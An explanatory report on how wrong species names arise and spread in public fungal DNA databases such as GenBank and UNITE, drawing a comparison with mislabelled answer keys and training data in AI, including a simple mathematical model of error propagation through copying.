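# Misidentified Entries in Public Sequence Databases and Mislabelled Data in AI: How Errors Arise, Spread and Are Corrected

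## What are reference databases, benchmark labels and training data?

A reference database is a public collection of labelled records that researchers compare with new material to name it. For fungi, the records are DNA sequences and the labels are species names. The most widely used collection of fungal sequences is GenBank, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs with partners in Europe and Japan. Some of the species names in it are wrong, about a fifth by one early estimate, so a biologist who names a new specimen after its closest match may copy a wrong name.

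Artificial intelligence (AI) research also depends on shared collections of labelled data. Developers train models on examples labelled by people or other models. They test the models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions, each with an answer key that lists the answers that count as correct. Relatively few groups build these collections, but many reuse them. As in sequence databases, some of the labels are wrong.

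### One fungus, from specimen to database record

Fungi are hard to identify by eye because their bodies are simple and the features that distinguish species are mostly in the spore-producing parts, which have to be examined under a microscope. In *Unambiguous identification of fungi*, Lücking, Aime and colleagues (2020) cite a check of historical cultures of the microfungus *Phoma* in which 23% of the names based on appearance were wrong. Fungi can also be identified from their DNA, and one of the paper's own cases, a bracket fungus from Vietnam with the code DB42771, shows how.

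In good practice, the collector of a fungus records the place and date, dries the fungus and deposits it in a public collection. It then serves as a voucher specimen, a preserved specimen that lets others check the name given to its DNA sequence. A mycologist who doubts the name can look at the spores again or extract the DNA a second time. Without a voucher, they can re-examine only the sequence.

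The laboratory then copies and reads a stretch of DNA about 600 bases long, called the internal transcribed spacer (ITS) region. It lies among the genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the cell's protein-making machinery. The cell transcribes the spacers and then cuts them out, so they can vary a good deal between species. Each genome holds many copies of the region, which makes it easy to amplify.

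A stretch of DNA works as a "barcode" when it differs more between species than within them. *Nuclear ribosomal internal transcribed spacer (ITS) region as a universal DNA barcode* (Schoch, Seifert and colleagues, 2012) compared candidate regions on 742 fungal samples. The probability of a correct identification was 0.73 for ITS and 0.76 for a protein-coding gene called RPB1. Schoch, Seifert and colleagues still proposed ITS because RPB1 often failed to amplify. In the oldest fungal lineages, RPB1 amplified 14% of the time and ITS 65%. The sequencing step relies on one region to tell species apart, but several medically and industrially important species of the mould *Aspergillus* have identical ITS sequences. The comparison also depended on labels, because the consortium had to assume that its own taxonomists had named the species correctly.

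The researcher then runs BLAST, a search program that ranks database sequences by their similarity to a new one. According to Nilsson, Ryberg and colleagues (2006), in *Taxonomic Reliability of DNA Sequences in Public Sequence Databases*, this step assumes that the database covers the species, that the stored names are right, and that everyone agrees on how to turn a list of matches into a name.

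Reference databases are far from complete. Mycologists know roughly 140,000 species of fungi out of an estimated 2.2 to 3.8 million. Dentinger and Suz (2014), in *What's for dinner?*, sequenced mushrooms from a packet of dried Chinese porcini bought in London and found three species, none of which had a scientific name, so no database search could have returned the correct name.

The search to identify the Vietnamese fungus ran into the other two problems. The three highest-ranked named matches, and six of the top ten, were labelled "cf. *cubensis*" (a tentative *Trametes cubensis*). A hurried user would have accepted that name. Lücking and colleagues instead aligned the sequence with many relatives at once and built an evolutionary tree, which placed it with *Trametes menziesii*, a species first described from Indonesia. Some of the reference sequences had the wrong names, and the ranking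 was misleading because a BLAST score depends on the length of the match as well as its closeness. Correct labels and sorting by percentage identity would have made the search much more reliable.

Finally the researcher submits the sequence to GenBank, usually under the name the search suggested. *How to publish a new fungal species, or name, version 3.0* recommends filling in the collector, collection date, country and culture collection, among other fields. Many submitters have left such fields empty. Of the 51,354 public fungal ITS sequences that Nilsson and colleagues examined in 2006, 82% had no explicit reference to a voucher, 63% had no country of origin, and fewer than 1% named the person who collected or identified the specimen. The public record can then come up as the best match in somebody else's search.

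Taxonomists use a type specimen to tie a name to an organism, much as a voucher ties a sequence to one. Under the International Association for Plant Taxonomy's *Article 7*, part of the international code for naming algae, fungi and plants, the type is the element to which a name is permanently attached, and it need not be the most typical example of its species. (This wording is from the 2018 edition, which the association replaced in July 2025.) If two mycologists disagree about what *Trametes menziesii* is, they go back to its type. A sequence from that specimen is therefore about as reliable a reference as a name can have, though it doesn't settle how different another fungus must be to count as a separate species.

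### Archives and curated resources

GenBank, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan are archives that exchange data daily and together form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such archives, where data are checked for errors only at submission, with "knowledgebases", which curators must keep in line with current knowledge. Many collections fall between the two.

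The archives' rules follow from that purpose. Under *INSDC Policy* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002), the submitting author is responsible for a record's accuracy, and every record will remain accessible by its accession number. According to NCBI's *RefSeq Help* (2011), the submitter owns a GenBank record and third parties cannot alter it. The archives are in any case too large to review by hand. The itemised figures in NCBI's notice of GenBank release 274.0 (October 2026) add up to about 7.0 billion records and 65.4 trillion bases.

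RefSeq is a curated resource. NCBI builds it from archive sequences but owns the resulting records, so its staff can change them. NCBI compares RefSeq to a review article and the archives to the research papers the review draws on. According to NCBI's *ITS process*, the fungal ITS part of RefSeq consists mostly of sequences from type specimens, and curators check a tree of these sequences for misplaced names.

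UNITE, a database that began with fungi and now covers all organisms with complex cells, takes in far more. *The UNITE database for molecular identification and taxonomic communication of fungi and other eukaryotes* (Abarenkov, Nilsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Every quarter, UNITE downloads new ITS sequences from the archives. Software discards non-ITS sequences and chimeras, which are artefacts spliced together from two organisms. UNITE then clusters the rest by similarity, and each cluster becomes a species hypothesis, a numbered group treated as roughly one species whether or not it has a Latin name. Users can add third-party annotations, which correct or add to entries submitted by someone else. UNITE gives extra weight to sequences from type specimens when assigning a name.

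As of March 2026, UNITE listed 3,846,536 ITS sequences and 239,180 fungal species hypotheses at a setting that keeps neighbouring clusters at least 1% apart. Clusters can change as new sequences are added. For example, two sequences that differ by 1.5% may be in separate clusters, but if someone deposits a third that differs from each by less than 1%, all three join one cluster.

UNITE is curated but still depends on the archives. In its 2023 release, 96% of the sequences read by the traditional one-specimen-at-a-time method came from the INSDC, and for most of them, identification started from the taxonomic name the submitter had given.

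### From a benchmark question to a published score

Suppose someone writes a multiple-choice question for a biology benchmark about which order of fungi contains the false chanterelle, *Hygrophoropsis aurantiaca*. The options are Agaricales, Boletales, Cantharellales and Russulales, and the writer enters Boletales in the answer key. A colleague may or may not check it. The question then goes into a file with several thousand others that anyone can download.

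A laboratory with a new model feeds it the questions one at a time. A short program picks the chosen option out of each reply and compares it with the key. If the benchmark has *N* questions, and *m*ᵢ and *k*ᵢ are the model's answer and the key's answer to question *i*, the score is

score = (number of questions for which *m*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ) ÷ *N*

The laboratory publishes that figure, and others compare it with the figures for rival models. The formula does not include the true answer. Treating the score as a measure of knowledge assumes that the question's author knew the answer, that exactly one option is defensible, that the key was typed correctly, and that the program read the reply correctly. If the key is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly loses a point.

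### What models learn from

Labelled training data consist of inputs paired with the outputs that a model should produce, such as a photograph and the word "chanterelle". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The labels may come from specialists, paid annotators who follow written instructions, captions that happened to accompany pictures on the web, or another model.

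Preference data record which of two replies to the same request a person, or a model used in place of a person, judged to be better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a model to give the kind of replies that people favour. Two careful annotators can disagree without either having made a mistake, because each label is a judgement.

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly unlabelled, on which a language model is first trained. The model learns to predict each word, or more precisely each word fragment, from those before it, so the targets come from the text itself. If a web page puts the false chanterelle in the wrong taxonomic order, training pushes the model to reproduce that error, even though the page contains no faulty label in the usual sense.

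### Four things that people call "error"

This report uses "label error" only for a label that is wrong by the standard its dataset claims to apply. Examples are the name *Trametes cubensis* on a specimen of *Trametes menziesii* and the answer "Cantharellales" in the key to the false chanterelle question. A "misidentified entry" is a label error in fungal data, where a record's sequence is filed under the wrong species name.

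Other labels were correct when they were written but are now out of date. Until recently, mycologists thought that the lichen-forming genus *Cora* had a single species; they now recognise nearly 200. An old record under the single name reflects what was known at the time. Pop and colleagues warn that users without the right training may read such historical labels as current. A benchmark question about the current British prime minister has the same defect if its answer key dates from 2023. Whether an outdated label counts as an error depends on what the collection is meant to provide. An old name in an archive faithfully records what the submitter believed, but it is an error in a curated resource that is meant to give the current name.

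Imprecise labels are correct but not specific enough. Nilsson, Larsson and colleagues (2018), in *The UNITE database for molecular identification of fungi*, mention sequences named only "Uncultured fungus". Lücking and colleagues use chanterelles to distinguish accuracy from precision. Accuracy means telling a true chanterelle from a false one, which belongs to a different order, and precision means telling which of several closely related true chanterelles it is. In an image collection, "dog" is precise enough unless the images are supposed to be labelled by breed.

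Some items have no single right answer. Major fungal databases use classifications that partly contradict one another, and more sequencing will not settle every dispute about where one genus should end and the next begin. UNITE's developers responded by letting users view the same sequences under several classifications. Ambiguous exam questions and most requests to pick the better of two poems present the same difficulty, and an answer key that allows only one answer per question hides the disagreement.

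### Random and systematic label noise

The same share of wrong labels can do much more harm in one collection than in another. A collection might hold 100 records, ten from each of ten species. In one version, a clerk mistypes one name in each species. Anyone who groups the records by sequence will find nine matching names and one different name in each group, and can use the majority to correct the odd one. Errors scattered like this, without pattern, are called random label noise.

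In another version, the clerk types perfectly, but the collector cannot tell two species apart and files all ten specimens of the rarer species under the name of the more common one. The error rate is again 10%. The ten records agree with one another, so a vote confirms the wrong name, and every later specimen of the rare species will match it. Errors that recur in the same way on similar items are called systematic label noise.

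By the same arithmetic, if ten of the 100 entries in an answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90. If those ten errors follow a popular misconception, a model that repeats it but makes no other mistakes scores 100 and ranks above the correct model. Ten unrelated typing errors would seldom favour any model in this way.

### The comparison to be tested

Do errors in AI benchmarks and training data enter, spread and persist as misidentified entries do in the fungal databases? Researchers who use a BLAST search to name a sequence often add it to the same database as a new record, whereas scoring a model adds nothing to the answer key. Errors in AI would therefore have to spread in other ways, such as through benchmarks built from older ones, models that label data for other models, or text that keeps circulating after someone has corrected it. How often does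 each of these happen, and has anyone measured it? It also matters who produces the labels, whether outsiders can check them against anything like a voucher specimen, and who can change an entry that has been shown to be wrong.

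## How many public fungal sequences carry the wrong name?

Mycologists usually put the share at about 20%. The figure comes from *On the unreliability of published DNA sequences* (2003), in which Bridge, Roberts and colleagues re-examined a limited set of named fungal sequences and concluded that up to a fifth might be unreliable. Later studies of fungi have reported rates from 10% to 87%, and a large study of animals reported a rate below 1%. Much of this variation arises because some teams counted records, while others counted species names or search results.

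### Comparing every sequence with every other

Nilsson and colleagues noted in 2006 that rigorous statistics on misnamed fungal sequences were still lacking. They looked for records that contradict each other, which requires no specimens. They compared their 51,354 ITS sequences with one another using BLAST and picked out nearly identical ones with different species names.

Suppose two records hold almost the same sequence under the names *X* and *Y*. If the ITS region separates those two species, both sequences came from a single species, and at least one of the names is wrong. The comparison can't show whether *X* is wrong, *Y* is wrong, or both are wrong because the fungus belongs to a third species. To decide, a taxonomist needs other evidence, such as a type specimen or a voucher.

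Two records with identical ITS sequences can carry different species names and both be correct, because some species, including some *Aspergillus*, share the same ITS sequence. Nilsson and colleagues required a much closer match than the informal rule that sequences less than 3% apart belong to one species. Their stricter threshold removes many false alarms, but not those caused by species with identical sequences.

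Only 15,491 of the sequences had a match close enough to use. Of these, 11% matched a different species in the same genus and another 7% matched a species in a different genus. After allowing for synonyms (different names for one species), 3,231 records were still in conflict, or 21% of the 15,491. Nilsson and colleagues gave the share of compromised names as 10% to 21%. The upper figure includes every record in a conflict, and the lower is roughly the share of wrong names if each conflict pairs one wrong name with one right one. The share could be below 10%, because if nine records named *X* and one named *Y* share a sequence, all ten are in conflict, though perhaps only one name is wrong.

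The method also misses any wrong name that all the near-identical records share, and it can't test a record that has no near-identical match. The 10% to 21% therefore applies to fewer than a third of the records. Nilsson and colleagues went beyond those records when they concluded that more than 10% of all public fungal ITS sequences had compromised names.

In their second test, Nilsson and colleagues searched the public archives as a user would. They used sequences from UNITE, which in 2006 was a small, closed-submission database of mycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with plant roots, and had well-documented names. The archives also held sequences under the same names for all 240 species tested, but for 49 of them (20%), the top match had a different species name. For another 20 species, the expected name was near the top of the list, but unidentified sequences obscured it.

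This result is more useful than the first because the expected names came from outside the archives and the test measured the risk users face. It doesn't show where the error lies, which could be in the top match, the archive's own record of the expected species, or both. With 240 species, chance alone could move the figure by about five percentage points either way. The species also came from one ecological group, which specialists had studied closely enough to build a database for it.

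### *Ganoderma*, name by name

Specialists in one genus can gather all its public sequences, build an evolutionary tree, work out which species each branch represents, and compare those species with the names on the records. This is a better check than looking for conflicts. Fryssouli, Zervakis and colleagues did this for *Ganoderma* in *A global meta-analysis of ITS rDNA sequences* (2020). *Ganoderma* is a genus of wood-rotting bracket fungi that includes the lingzhi mushroom of traditional Asian medicine. They sorted 3,908 sequences into 80 species and several less certain groups.

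Of the 482 records named *Ganoderma lucidum*, 375 (78%) belonged to 24 other species. Of the records named *G. australe*, 87% belonged to other species, but almost all those named *G. lingzhi* were correctly named. The table below shows, for five species names, how many records with the name belong to that species and how many of the species' records have that name.

| Species | Records with this name | Correctly named | Records belonging to the species | Share of these with its name |
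|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G. lucidum* | 482 | 107 (22%) | 153 | 70% |
| *G. australe* | 212 | 27 (13%) | 80 | 34% |
| *G. resinaceum* | 177 | 105 (59%) | 131 | 80% |
| *G. lingzhi* | 337 | 333 (99%) | 615 | 54% |
| *G. multipileum* | 23 | 22 (96%) | 243 | 9% |

The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether a researcher searches by name or by sequence. Nearly all the records named *G. multipileum* are correctly named, but a researcher who searches with the sequence of an unidentified *G. multipileum* specimen will mostly find records named *G. lucidum* (105 of them) or just "*Ganoderma* sp." (112). Published error rates usually describe searches by name, so they don't show how often a search by sequence returns a wrong or incomplete name.

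Many of the wrong names involving *G. lucidum* come from a change in taxonomy. The species was first described from England, but mycologists long used its name for the medicinal mushroom of East Asia too. In 2012 taxonomists proposed a separate name, *G. lingzhi*, for the Asian fungus. Of the 375 records that Fryssouli and colleagues counted as wrong, 206 were *G. lingzhi*. Any that predate the proposal are outdated rather than misidentified.

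An earlier study of the same genus shows how much the error rate depends on which names are accepted. Jargalmaa, Eimes and colleagues (2017), in *Taxonomic evaluation of selected Ganoderma species and database sequence validation*, regarded *G. lingzhi* as a synonym of *G. sichuanense*, a 1983 name that would take priority because it is older. Accepting *lucidum*, *lingzhi* and *sichuanense* as labels for the Asian species, they found that 115 of 354 records (32%) belonged to other species. If the 206 *G. lingzhi* records in the later study also count as acceptable, its error rate for *G. lucidum* falls from 78% to 35%.

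Taxonomists have not settled who is right about the name. Jargalmaa and colleagues relied on an epitype, a specimen designated later to fix a name's meaning when the original type is not enough. Its sequence was nearly identical to those of their Korean specimens. Fryssouli and colleagues used a sequence from the original type of *G. sichuanense*. It fell on a different branch from *G. lingzhi*, so they kept the two species separate.

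About a third of the *G. lucidum* records are wrong under either scheme. Neither that figure nor the 78% is the error rate for the whole genus, because Fryssouli and colleagues chose their worst examples from the most heavily used names. Other names were far more accurate, and all 84 *G. zonatum* sequences were labelled correctly. Jargalmaa and colleagues reported problems with 65% of more than 600 *Ganoderma* sequences, but they counted ambiguous labels as well as wrong ones.

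### Club and coral fungi in Sydney

A more recent figure of 20% comes from *Diverse, Cryptic, and Undescribed* (McPherson, Gillings and Ghaly, 2025), a survey of three genera of club and coral fungi in a forest in northern Sydney. To name their specimens, the researchers downloaded 380 complete ITS sequences from NCBI, covering 128 named species, and grouped all the sequences into clusters at 97% similarity. If the names were right and each cluster was a species, all sequences with the same name should have fallen into one cluster, but about a fifth of the names were split across several.

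Some of these were clearly mistakes. Sequences named *Clavulinopsis fusiformis* fell into seven clusters scattered across the genus's evolutionary tree, too far apart to be variants of one species. In other cases the clusters were neighbours. McPherson and colleagues thought these probably reflected species complexes, groups of closely related fungi that taxonomists have not yet divided into separate species. A name applied to a whole complex may be imprecise rather than wrong.

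McPherson and colleagues measured the share of names that failed, which is different from the share of records that are misidentified, although they described their result as agreeing with the usual estimate of 20% of records. One misfiled record is enough to make a name fail, even if all its other records are correct. The test also misses some errors, because a species with only one sequence can never fall into two clusters, however wrong its name is, and the collection averaged just three sequences per species. The study does confirm that badly wrong names were still in the archives in February 2025, when the team downloaded its data.

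It also found a larger obstacle to identifying fungi in Australia, which is the lack of named reference sequences. The Sydney specimens formed 80 clusters, and only nine matched a named reference sequence. The names in the database hardly mattered for the other 71, because no named sequence was close enough to identify them.

### Two months for about twenty names

Tree-building still relies on sequences and the information attached to them. Hofstetter, Buyck and colleagues (2019), in *The unbearable lightness of sequenced-based identification*, checked individual identifications in much more depth. The Swiss forest authorities wanted to know the conservation value of a protected beech forest at Montricher, so the team collected 294 fruiting bodies, obtained ITS sequences from 283 of them, and named them with BLAST. The results were impressive for a dry year and four small plots, with six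 species never before recorded in Switzerland and several that were rare or threatened there.

The team then re-examined about 20 of the most interesting names. They read the original publications, traced type specimens, aligned sequences, and in one case wrote to the scientists who had submitted a record. This took nearly two months of full-time work.

One of the supposed first records was *Cibaomyces glutinis*, a small mushroom described from Asia. The Swiss sequence matched a GenBank record of that name at 100%, and an expert in the group had identified the specimen behind the record. But the published photograph showed a mushroom of a different colour, and the sequences from the Asian type material were only 83% to 84% similar. The submitters' original data showed that names and sequences had become misaligned when they uploaded the batch. The Swiss mushroom was *Rhizomarasmius setosus*,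 which is common in Switzerland.

Other corrections also replaced the names of rare species with those of common ones. A supposed first record of *Laxitextum incrustatum* was probably the common *Laxitextum bicolor*, and a supposed *Lactarius helvus*, a vulnerable species, was the common *Lactarius pallidus*. Conversely, a bracket fungus whose best match was *Antrodiella faginea* turned out to be *A. stipitata*, a species described from China that nobody had recorded in Europe. The check upheld some of the first records, including those of two *Cortinarius* species.

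Hofstetter and colleagues estimated that around 30% of sequences are wrongly named and suggested that the share had grown since earlier estimates of 10% to 20%. The case histories are strong evidence about individual records, but they don't support a trend. The team deliberately chose species that were new to the country, rare or hard to tell apart, and a common mushroom can look like a new record because it was given the wrong name. A sample chosen this way will contain more errors than the database as a whole.

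### "Uncultured fungus"

Many records cannot have the wrong species name because they have none. In *The curse of the uncultured fungus*, Abarenkov, Kristiansson and colleagues (2022) examined 767,918 roughly full-length fungal ITS sequences that were public in November 2020. They found that 42% lacked a full species name, compared with 27% in a 2006 set that was selected somewhat differently. Submitters had named 95,055 of the sequences (12%) only to kingdom level, with labels such as "uncultured fungus" or "fungal sp.".

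These labels are imprecise but true, so counting them as misidentifications would confuse imprecision with error. Including them in the total number of records understates the share of wrong names among records that have species names.

To test whether submitters could have chosen better names, the team reconstructed what each would have seen in a search, using sequences in the same UNITE cluster, at a 3% threshold, that had been public for at least seven days when the new record appeared. In 73% of cases, a close match had a more informative name. A genus name was available for 64% and a species name for 60%. Counting more distant matches, down to 80% similarity, 90% of the sequences could have had a better label. The proportion did not fall between 2001 and 2020.

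Mycologists themselves produced about 22% of the needlessly vague records. Abarenkov and colleagues counted anyone who published in a mycology journal as a mycologist, a definition they admitted was crude.

An available species name was not necessarily correct, though. In the 2006 test with 240 species, the top match had an unexpected species name a fifth of the time, so submitters who copied it would have made some imprecise records wrong. Copying an order or family name is much less risky, and one was available among the close matches for about two-thirds of the vague records.

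### Clusters with several names

UNITE publishes a running count of its species hypotheses (sequence clusters) that contain more than one species name, which appears to be a current measure of the problem. In its *Species Hypotheses statistics* for version 10.2, dated September 2026, the fungal groups add up to 248,638 clusters at the setting that keeps neighbouring clusters at least 1% apart. About a third of these (86,119) contain at least one species name, and 11,248 of those (13%) contain two or more.

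A cluster can have several names without any of its records being misidentified, so the 13% is not an error rate. Some clusters have several names because the names are synonyms. Others contain distinct species that the ITS region barely separates. In *Ganoderma*, for example, Fryssouli and colleagues found that *G. carnosum* and *G. oregonense* differ by only about 0.3% on average, well within UNITE's 1% setting, so the software would tend to group them even if every record had the right name. A wider setting merges more species, so it should produce more clusters with several names from the same records.

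The count can also be too low. A cluster with a single name is not counted even if all its records share the same mistake, and a cluster with one stray record among hundreds counts the same as one split evenly between two names. The count is still useful for finding clusters to check, and a specialist could reasonably start with the more than 4,000 that have at least three species names.

### The dispute over GenBank's reliability

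In *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*, Leray, Knowlton and colleagues (2019) clustered mitochondrial sequences from animals by similarity and used evolutionary trees to check the results. They estimated that fewer than 1% of the sequences were misidentified at the genus level. They called the identifications surprisingly accurate and thought that earlier worries had rested on limited analyses of particular groups.

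Locatelli, McIntyre and colleagues (2020) replied in *GenBank's reliability is uncertain for biodiversity researchers seeking species-level assignment for eDNA*. Environmental DNA, or eDNA, is genetic material recovered from water, soil or air, and researchers often need to know which species it came from. A low error rate for genera doesn't tell them how often the species name is wrong. In their answer, Leray and colleagues accepted that measuring accuracy at the species level would require experts in each group.

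Both sides can be right, because a record can have the correct genus but the wrong species. Fryssouli and colleagues retrieved 3,970 *Ganoderma* records and rejected only 58, about 1.5%, as wrongly assigned to the genus, which is close to the animal figure. But most of the records labelled *G. lucidum* and *G. australe* in the same archive had the wrong species name. The labels are therefore reasonably reliable for finding out whether a forest soil contains *Ganoderma*, but not for telling a medicinal species from its relatives.

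The difference between animals and fungi may also be real. Nilsson and colleagues had suggested that their estimates might not apply to other organisms, because fungi are so hard to identify. But the animal study used a different stretch of DNA and reported results at a different taxonomic level, so comparing its 1% directly with the fungal 20% is weak evidence of which kingdom has the better labels.

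A search for conflicting names can find a mistake only after somebody has deposited a similar sequence under another name. In 2006, no record could contradict the use of *G. lucidum* for the Asian mushroom by calling it *G. lingzhi*, because that name did not yet exist. Once taxonomists introduced it and began to use it in new records, the old records conflicted with the new ones. The error rate measured this way can therefore rise as taxonomy improves, even if nobody makes a new mistake.

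A reasonable working estimate is still that 10% to 20% of public fungal sequences carry the wrong species name, but the best evidence for it is twenty years old and covers only the records that Nilsson and colleagues could test. None of these studies checked a random sample of all fungal records against their specimens. At the Montricher team's pace, checking 400 records would take more than three years, and many would have no specimen to check, since most records in the 2006 study listed no voucher.

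## How does one wrong name spread to later records and studies?

Suppose a laboratory sequences fungus *X* but deposits the sequence under the name of fungus *Y*. A second laboratory later sequences another specimen of *X* and runs a BLAST search, which ranks the first record at the top. The second laboratory therefore submits its own sequence as *Y* too. The database now holds two wrong records, both named *Y*, so a third laboratory that finds them will have more reason to trust the name than the second one had.

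Biologists call this kind of chain transitive annotation. Pop and colleagues use the term for labels based on other computed labels, and they think the practice is common. In 2017, 214,000 proteins in UniProt, a large protein database, had a unique enzyme classification. Experiments supported only about 7,000 of those classifications, and software had supplied the rest.

Copying can put a wrong name on a new record in two ways. In an inherited error, the submitter copies a name that was already wrong in an earlier record, as the second laboratory did. In a transfer error, the submitter copies a correct name to a sequence it does not fit. For example, if a species has no record in the database, the best match may be a correctly named relative, and a user who accepts that name for the new sequence creates a wrong record. This could easily have happened with the unnamed porcini from the London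 packet.

A wrong name stops spreading if someone examines the specimen, builds an evolutionary tree, or submits the sequence with only a genus name. Ecologists who survey fungi by mass sequencing have less chance to do this, because they use software to name thousands of sequences as the last step of their work. *Simple Matching Using QIIME 2 and RDP Reveals Misidentified Sequences* calls mislabelled references a major concern for such studies.

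### The *Xylodon* records

*Xylodon* is a genus of fungi that form thin crusts on dead wood. In *Taxonomic evaluation of Xylodon (Hymenochaetales, Basidiomycota) in Korea*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2021) sorted 172 Korean specimens into nine species by appearance and confirmed the groups with DNA from representative specimens. They then checked GenBank against their sequences. Of the 553 ITS records that belonged to the nine species, 404 (73%) had names the team called misleading. That count includes outdated synonyms and vague labels such as "uncultured fungus", so the actual misidentification rate is lower.

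Two of the species account for most of the errors. Of the 260 ITS records of *Xylodon flaviporus*, only nine had the right name. Another 63 were labelled as its relative *X. ovisporus*, and 188 as *Hyphodontia tropica*, a name that does not meet the naming code's requirements and that earlier taxonomists had merged into *X. ovisporus*. Conversely, 63 of the 77 records that belonged to *X. ovisporus* were labelled *flaviporus*, under various genus names. Yet 54 of the 58 records of *X. nespori*, in the same genus and archive, had the right name.

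A careful observer can tell *flaviporus* from *ovisporus* because the first has fewer than four pores per millimetre, the second has more, and their spores differ slightly in size. Cho and colleagues think the misidentifications began with the earliest GenBank sequences of the two species, when some researchers relied on appearance without building a phylogenetic tree and others on sequence alignment alone. Later submitters then named their sequences from BLAST searches, and the wrong records accumulated.

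This history is plausible, but the team did not trace it record by record. Mycologists can independently confuse two similar species, which could explain the 63 records misnamed in each direction. Copying better explains *Hyphodontia tropica*, since many people are unlikely to have chosen such an obscure name independently, though one project could have submitted a large batch. Reconstructing the submitters' searches, as Abarenkov and colleagues did for "uncultured fungus" records, would show how many of the wrong names were already at the top of the search results.

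### A simple model of copying

How much damage can copying do? Let *e* be the share of records in a database that are wrong. A share *c* of new submitters copy the name of a randomly chosen existing record. The others identify their material independently and are wrong at a rate *b*. When a submitter copies a correct name, it fails to fit the new sequence at a rate *d*. A copied name is therefore wrong if the source was wrong, which happens with probability *e*, or if the source was right and the transfer failed, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*d*. The error rate among new records is

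(1 − *c*)*b* + *c*[*e* + (1 − *e*)*d*]

The database's own rate stops changing when new records are wrong exactly as often as old ones. Setting the expression equal to *e* and solving gives

*e* = [(1 − *c*)*b* + *cd*] ÷ (1 − *c* + *cd*)

Suppose that independent identifications are wrong 5% of the time, 90% of submitters copy, and 2% of transfers from correct records fail. The error rate then settles at 0.023 ÷ 0.118, or about 19.5%, nearly four times the rate for independent identifications. If transfers never fail, the formula reduces to *b*, and the rate settles at 5% however many people copy. The table shows the settled rate for other values, with *b* fixed at 5%.

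| Share of submitters who copy (*c*) | No transfer errors | *d* = 1% | *d* = 2% | *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 12.8% | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| 99% | 5% | 52% | 68% | 84% |

Copying names accurately doesn't change the error rate, because it multiplies right and wrong records equally. Mistakes made in transferring names raise the rate. Each mistake adds little, but later submitters copy it, and only independent identifications reduce the proportion of wrong names.

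The 19.5% is close to the usual estimate for fungi, but this is partly a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and the rate would take a very long time to reach that level. Each time the database doubles, the gap between the current rate and 19.5% shrinks by only about 8%. A database that starts at 5% reaches 8.4% after growing tenfold and 13% after growing a thousandfold. The number of public fungal ITS sequences in the studies by Nilsson and by Abarenkov grew about fifteenfold between 2006 and 2020, which in this model would raise the rate from 5% to 9%.

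Copying spreads wrong names even when it is accurate. Suppose a database of 100 records, five of them wrong, grows to 10,000, with 90% of submitters copying existing names and no transfer errors. On average 500 records will be wrong, and about 445 of those will be copies of older mistakes. Someone who finds ten records with the same wrong name may take them for ten independent identifications, when nine are copies of the first. Copying turns random label noise into systematic noise, because a single typing error can become the majority name. *No wisdom in the crowd*, an article on genome annotation, also argues against trusting labels merely because they are common, since an anonymous majority vote does not produce knowledge.

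Published estimates can spread in the same way. *The molecular revolution in fungal diagnostics* (Gherbawy, Al-Harthi and colleagues, 2025) is a review that repeats an earlier estimate that 10% to 20% of fungal sequences are misannotated, so it provides no additional evidence for that figure.

Copying also makes the share of wrong records differ between species. Suppose a species starts with one right record and one wrong one, and every later submitter faithfully copies a random existing record. Averaged over many such species, half the records stay wrong. For any single species, though, the final share of wrong records is equally likely to fall anywhere between none and all, a standard result for the model known as Pólya's urn. The first few records largely decide the outcome. *Xylodon nespori* may have mostly correct records, and *X. flaviporus* hardly any, partly because of who happened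 to submit first.

Real submitters copy the name of the closest match rather than a random one, so errors cluster around particular species, and transfer errors are most likely where the database has gaps. The model also leaves out corrections, and none of the fungal studies described so far measured *c* or *d*.

Walter Gilks and colleagues published a more developed model for proteins in 2002, in *Percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences*. Biologists often infer what a protein does by copying the description of a similar protein. Gilks's team assumed that the copied description may itself be a copy, that some copies go wrong, and that users generally cannot tell how a protein got its description. They modelled the resulting chains of misannotation with probabilities and concluded that repeated copying steadily degrades the database. This agrees with the simple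 model whenever *d* is above zero. Both results assume that copying sometimes fails, and neither is a measurement of a real database.

One estimate suggests that transfer errors can be far more frequent than 2%. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, studied protein descriptions that use the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do. They added errors to the descriptions at known rates, measured how much each addition reduced the precision of BLAST-based labelling, and used the results to estimate how many errors were already present. They estimated that 49% of the descriptions that curators had based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others and 28% to 30% of the whole collection.

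Those figures imply that *d*, the share of transfers from correct records that fail, is about 28% if curators copied from the collection at random, or about 40% if they copied only from descriptions made without similarity searches. Both values assume that the two groups of proteins were equally hard to describe. That may be untrue, because curators probably relied on similarity when they had no better evidence. A protein's function is also harder to infer from its sequence than a fungus's species usually is.

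### Links between databases

Copies also pass from one database to another. The 2002 model covered a single database, and *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended it to collections arranged in levels. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes the real arrangement as a network in which each record is a point and each relationship between two records is a line.

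Database records can be related in three ways. One record can generate another, as when a gene sequence in GenBank automatically produces a protein record elsewhere. A record can pass on its labels, as when software describes a new protein by copying the description of an old one. Two records can also be similar in sequence, species or function, whether or not anyone has linked them. A single GenBank submission may produce records in several protein databases and a reworked version in RefSeq, and all of these can supply labels to future submissions. Anyone who corrects the original also has to find the others.

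Among the errors that spread through this network, Goudey and colleagues list inherited errors and over-prediction, their term for copying a label to a record that is too dissimilar. They also list staleness, where a source record changes but the records that depend on it do not. Outdated fungal names persist in this way too.

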